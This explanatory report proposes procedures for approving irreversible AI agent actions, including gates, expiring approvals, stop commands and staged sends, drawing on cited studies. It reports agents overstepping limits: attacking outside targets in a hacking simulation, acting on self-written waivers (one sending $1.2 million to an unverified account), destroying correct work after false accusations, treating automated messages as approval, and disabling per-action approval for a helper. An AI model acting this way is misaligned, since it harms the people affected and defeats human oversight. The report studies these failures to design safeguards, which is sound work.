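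## Approving and running plan segments that cannot keep a fallback

An AI agent can follow the same default as planners for automated cars: no segment is approved unless a verified fallback will still exist when it ends. This is often easier for an agent, because a car in traffic has to keep finding somewhere safe to stop, while an agent that has saved its drafts and sent nothing can usually wait for days.

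Some useful jobs still fail the test. For example, an agent cannot recall an email once a customer has read it. The planner should first look for a version of the step that keeps a fallback, such as a scheduled message that the agent can cancel before it goes out. If there is none, someone has to decide whether to make an exception.

### A procedure for exceptions

The procedure proposed below combines ideas from takeoff planning, anaesthesia, Shuttle launches and reactor licensing. The combination is untested on AI agents.

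1. Put the uncovered step in a segment of its own, which starts in one safe state and ends in the next.
2. Before that segment starts, do every check that does not require the step itself.
3. Write down the conditions that must hold at the moment of entry.
4. Give the approval an expiry time.
5. Name the last moment at which the agent can still stop.
6. Write instructions for a failure after that moment.
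7. Name the next safe state, where the agent will wait for its next approval.
8. Name the person who accepts the risk.
9. Limit how often the agent may repeat the step under one approval.

Putting an irreversible step in its own segment makes it harder to overlook. If an agent pays a supplier in the middle of a segment that also reads invoices and updates a ledger, one approval covers everything and the reviewer may not notice the payment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, adds that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so any harm it does includes whatever follows from it.

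A segment can also be too short. Suppose an agent is moving an office's phone number to a new provider, and the old provider has to release the number first. Pausing for approval between the release and the move would leave the office without a phone, so both actions belong in the same segment.

#### Written entry conditions

Agents follow written rules much more reliably than they guess what a user would want. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 invented scenarios in which an agent had to choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. How often a model chose to act varied across equivalent versions of the same question, by 4 percentage points for the steadiest model and 52.5 for the least steady. People also found the scenarios hard, and the three who labelled them all agreed on only 79.

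Three of the models were also tested on cases where a written policy determined the answer. They scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were simple, so the scores may not hold for long jobs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

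A good entry condition is one that a program can check, such as "the account number matches the signed contract". A condition like "the payment looks right" leaves the agent to decide what counts as right, much like a pilot told to stop if the aircraft is "unsafe to fly".

#### Approvals that expire

An open-ended approval can be carried over to tasks that nobody had in mind. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the scripted user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a much more serious task.

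Without a note, the agents almost always checked before an irreversible action. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Raters judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the user's instruction. In one illustration, a waiver given during a clean-up led an agent to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

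Reading the notes would not have been a sufficient safeguard, because a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. Each approval should therefore be kept in a separate record that names the action, and a program outside the agent should enforce its limits. The approval should expire when the segment ends, or earlier if the facts behind it change, for example if a supplier sends new bank details.

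#### The person who accepts the risk

*Sapien* (2026), a design for software that keeps an agent within its user's request, uses a separate confirmation policy to decide how much risk is acceptable. The software cannot work this out from the request alone. For example, whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on how reversible it is and on the user's tolerance for risk.

The person who accepts the risk should have authority over whatever the step could damage. This is often not the person who typed the request. For example, a junior employee may be able to ask an agent to write to every customer but lack the authority to risk the company's relationship with those customers.

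### What a stop command should do

An instruction to "stop" is ambiguous during a transfer, because halting halfway can be worse than finishing. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from an old system to a new one. For each account, it locks the account, copies the data, switches the login to the new system and unlocks the account. An immediate halt could leave a customer locked out of both systems.

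| When the command arrives | What the agent should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before it locks an account | start nothing | the customer stays on the old system |
| While it copies the data | discard the copy and unlock the account | the customer stays on the old system |
| After it switches the login | finish and unlock the account | the customer is on the new system |

Switching the login is a point of no return, like V1 in a takeoff. The command always takes effect within one account, and the agent does not start on another.

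The right response also depends on why someone wants to stop. If the new system turns out to belong to a fraudster, finishing the transfer is the worst option. Each segment therefore needs two commands, one to end at the nearest safe state and one to halt immediately, even if that leaves work half-finished. The agent itself may have failed, so another program or person must also be able to clean up without it, using a log of completed actions.

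The plan also has to specify what the agent does if nobody replies. Until the last moment when it can still stop, the agent should treat a missing reply as no approval. After that moment, it should continue to the next safe state without waiting for anyone.

### Emailing 20,000 customers

Suppose an agent has to tell 20,000 customers about a change to their bills. It cannot recall the messages once they are sent, but it can draft them all first. A program can then compare every name, address and amount with the customer database, and a person can read a selection. These checks carry no risk to customers, so they should be done before any message is sent.

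Some faults appear only after sending, such as a link that fails outside the company's network. The agent therefore sends a first batch of 200. The approval for it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | send 200 messages, and nothing else |
| Entry conditions | every draft matches the database, the prices have not changed since the check, and support staff are on duty |
| Expiry | 5 pm today, or any change to the text or the mailing list |
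| Last moment to stop | just before the agent hands the batch to the mail server |
| If a fault appears afterwards | send no more, tell the support staff, and draft a correction for a person to approve |
| Next safe state | nothing in the queue, and a complete list of who has received what |
| Who accepts the risk | the head of customer service |
| Repetitions | none, as each later batch needs a new approval |

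If all the messages contain the same error and it shows at once, the first batch confines it to 1% of customers. A clean batch is much weaker evidence about faults that affect only a few messages. Suppose *K* of the 20,000 messages are faulty and the agent picks the batch at random. Each faulty message has a 99% chance of falling outside the batch, so:

chance that the batch contains no fault ≈ 0.99^*K*

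This stays above 5% until *K* reaches about 298. Two hundred faultless messages therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, and nearly 300 customers could still receive a faulty message. Larger batches lower the limit:

| Messages sent so far, all faultless | Faulty messages that could remain |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 298 |
| 1,000 | about 58 |
| 3,000 | about 18 |
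| 10,000 | about 4 |

The agent could pause at each of these points. The early pauses have little downside and catch the faults that would affect the most people. By the last pause, half the customers have received their message, so a fault found then is already widespread.

The figures also assume that somebody notices every fault in the batch. If only one faulty message in ten leads to a complaint, 200 messages without a complaint are compatible with about 3,000 faults. The agent also has to wait long enough for complaints to arrive. If customers take a day to spot a wrong amount, a ten-minute pause is too short.

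Choosing part of the batch deliberately can help more than making it larger. Suppose the template goes wrong only for 30 customers with joint accounts. A random batch of 200 messages has a 74% chance of including none of these customers, but a batch with a few messages for every account type is certain to include some. The planner has to think of account type beforehand, though, and random selection can catch faults nobody thought of, so a sensible batch includes both deliberately and randomly chosen messages.

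### How well action gates work

A *gate* is a program that intercepts an agent's irreversible calls and blocks them until some condition holds. Two studies from 2026 tested gates on agents that "repair" something that was working and agents that act on information nobody has checked. An approval procedure also has to handle both problems.

#### Agents that face a false accusation

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when a message blames correct work, either their own or someone else's, for a problem it did not cause. The agents could not get the evidence that would have settled whether the work was at fault, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information.

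Across 365 tasks, 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate and that it had no replacement, then removed the certificate and took the secure site offline. Instructions for what to do after a failure matter because an agent left to improvise may turn a false alarm into a real outage.

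Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on two of the more error-prone models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. They ran each model in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | |
| Written rule: find new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 69% |
| Gate: block irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% | 72% |
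| The same gate, active only after signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 74% |

The written rule achieved nearly as much as the gates without blocking any actions. But a gate can stop an agent that has read the rule and decided to act anyway. Models often damaged work after citing the evidence in the work's favour, and this was the most common kind of failure among the strongest models.

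All the accusations in the test were false, so a gate that refused every change would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future work, so nobody yet knows how often the gates would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

#### Agents that act on unsettled information

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that share a memory. In such a system, one agent may pay a refund because another recorded that the order qualified, even though that entry was mistaken or out of date. MemTX treats each new entry as a draft. It checks the entry's source, dates and any conflict with other entries before accepting it, and it blocks irreversible calls while relevant drafts are unsettled.

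The tests included controls, in which the right answer was to act. The main set had 60 traps and 30 controls, and a harder set had 40 traps and 16 controls. All nine methods compared allowed 91% to 98% of legitimate actions across five models, so MemTX did not get its results by refusing more than its rivals. At those rates, an agent that makes 100 legitimate irreversible calls a day could expect two to nine refusals.

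In a separate test of 24 refund cases, MemTX was the only method that produced no harmful refunds with any of the five models. By the same calculation as for the emails, 24 cases without a harmful refund are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 12%.

The runs with language models mostly used a weaker form of the gate, which checks only for unsettled drafts. The strict form also requires at least one fully vetted entry. When Li and colleagues applied it to every transaction, starting from a memory with no vetted entries, task success fell by up to 9 percentage points on the main set and 30 on the harder one. The strict form also has a gap, because an unrelated vetted entry satisfies it.

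In some tests, the gate correctly rejected an out-of-date entry, but the agent retried in a new transaction and the entry went through. An approval procedure that limits repetitions should therefore count refused attempts as well as successful ones. In other tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without recording its source, and every method failed every such case. Reviewers should therefore not assume that the agent has declared all its sources.

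MemTX also fixes in advance whether each tool is reversible. This scheme does not fit a refund that the company can cancel only until the bank settles it, so the entry conditions have to account for the settlement deadline.

### Whether agents ask and people check

Many designs let the agent decide when to ask for approval. This is risky, because models ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally reran 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, always including a way to ask the user, and every model asked less often than before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

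OpenAI measures how often its models do something unintended in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. It runs the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when the agent must get the user's approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
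| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model. GPT-6 Astra did much better from the start, but even with the policy it made an unauthorised transaction in about one test in 23. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer. The figures count bad outcomes but not unnecessary questions, so they do not show the downsides of the added caution.

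Asking for approval is also useless if the agent does not wait for an answer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions while it continues with work that does not depend on the reply. In the UK institute's hacking simulation, the model often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it recognised the messages were automated. A gate should therefore accept an approval only after confirming that it came from a person with the right authority.

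The agent also should not be able to change the gate. In simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, about one in 1,600. In one example, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. The model gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions.

#### Asking a question that someone can answer

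A request for approval should name one action and require only a yes or a no. Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead". In the 120 cases where agents simply asked for permission, they carried out the action 97.5% of the time. When they also asked about timing, they acted only a third of the time, because a yes did not tell them when to act.

The opposite mistake is to find an approval where nobody gave one. One version of the reversibility checker POLAR asks the user for approval, but according to Kang and colleagues, it first searches the user's recent messages for a word of consent. A customer's "yes" to a different question could therefore count as approval.

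The request should also repeat the facts that matter to the decision. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on web tasks in which a recorded fact about a person made the final confirmation harmful. When asked at that point whether to proceed, the agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the record on screen showed the fact, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier. A person who sees only a "confirm payment?" box has the same disadvantage.

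#### People who approve too readily

A human approver has little reason to keep reading carefully if mistakes are rare. If one request in 500 is wrong, an approver who approves everything unread is right 499 times out of 500. Approvers wrongly learn from this that careful reading is unnecessary, just as crews who fly through an avoid region without trouble learn that it is safe.

Requests that interrupt too much ordinary work make this worse, and some of the broader rules for pausing agents would interrupt most jobs. Tired reviewers may then tell the agent to stop asking. Experiments by Liang and colleagues show how much damage such a waiver can do later, but they used a scripted user, so they do not measure how often real people give one.

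A company can test how well its reviewers catch bad requests by occasionally sending them one it knows is wrong, set up so that it has no effect even if approved. This resembles the proposal to give airline pilots unannounced failures in the simulator. If reviewers catch only half of these test requests, the company should assume they also miss about half of the real bad ones, and send them fewer requests.

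### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

The helicopter rules can reduce risk by limiting exposure time, because an engine is about as likely to fail in one second as in the next. An agent's mistake is often in the decision itself. If it has chosen the wrong bank account, making the payment faster does not correct the error.

Acting faster helps only against failures that arise during the step, such as a lost connection or a colleague changing the same file. It doesn't help with a bad decision and may leave less time to notice one. For most agents, waiting longer before a step that has no fallback is safer than completing the step faster.

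Agents' errors are also less independent than engine failures. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake on one request in 1,000, and 1,000 copies of it each handle one request. If the errors are independent, about one copy makes the mistake. If all the requests are alike and the copies share the flaw, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy makes it at once. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but a company can absorb one wrong payment more easily than 1,000.

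The same problem weakens a second check by a similar model. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but they may miss the full 10% if they share the same blind spots.

The error rate also depends heavily on the input. In the false-accusation tests, on average, 11% of later operations failed after neutrally worded accusations and 36% after accusations from someone in authority. Changing only the harness raised the share of runs in which Grok 4.5 did damage from 27% to 43%. In the memory experiments, a single remark about a trivial chore raised some agents' rate of unsafe actions from almost zero to more than half. Unlike an engine, an agent can be made to fail by what it is told, and an attacker can search for inputs that do this.

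Even if an agent's error rate were stable, it would be hard to show that the rate met aviation's standard. To show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less than once in 20 million actions, the target for helicopters, a company would need about 60 million actions without an error. It would then have to restart the count for a new version of the model.

#### Budgets that count actions

A risk budget can still work if it counts actions instead of seconds and limits the total loss without relying on an error rate. Suppose an agent may refund up to £50 at a time, and no more than 20 times before a person reviews the refunds. It can lose at most £1,000 between reviews, even if every refund is wrong. The old European limits on passenger numbers worked similarly.

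The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, since ten copies with separate allowances could lose £10,000. The review must also be able to detect the errors, or the loss continues into the next period.

Staged release is particularly good at catching shared errors. If every copy of a model makes the same mistake on the same kind of message, the first batch is very likely to reveal it. Staging is worst at catching faults that only rare inputs trigger, so the choice of the first batch matters a lot.

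Some evidence suggests that the number of actions is a sensible unit. OpenAI gave its personal agents, called dots, a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing, often without an explicit announcement. The agents moderately overstepped their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A constant chance per intervening task would have produced about 16%, so most of the increase could come from doing more tasks. None of the violations was severe.

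Some single actions can do more harm than any budget should allow. An agent that publishes a hospital's patient records cannot usefully start with a batch of 200, because those patients would already have lost their privacy. The planner has to find another way to do the job, or the person responsible has to refuse it.
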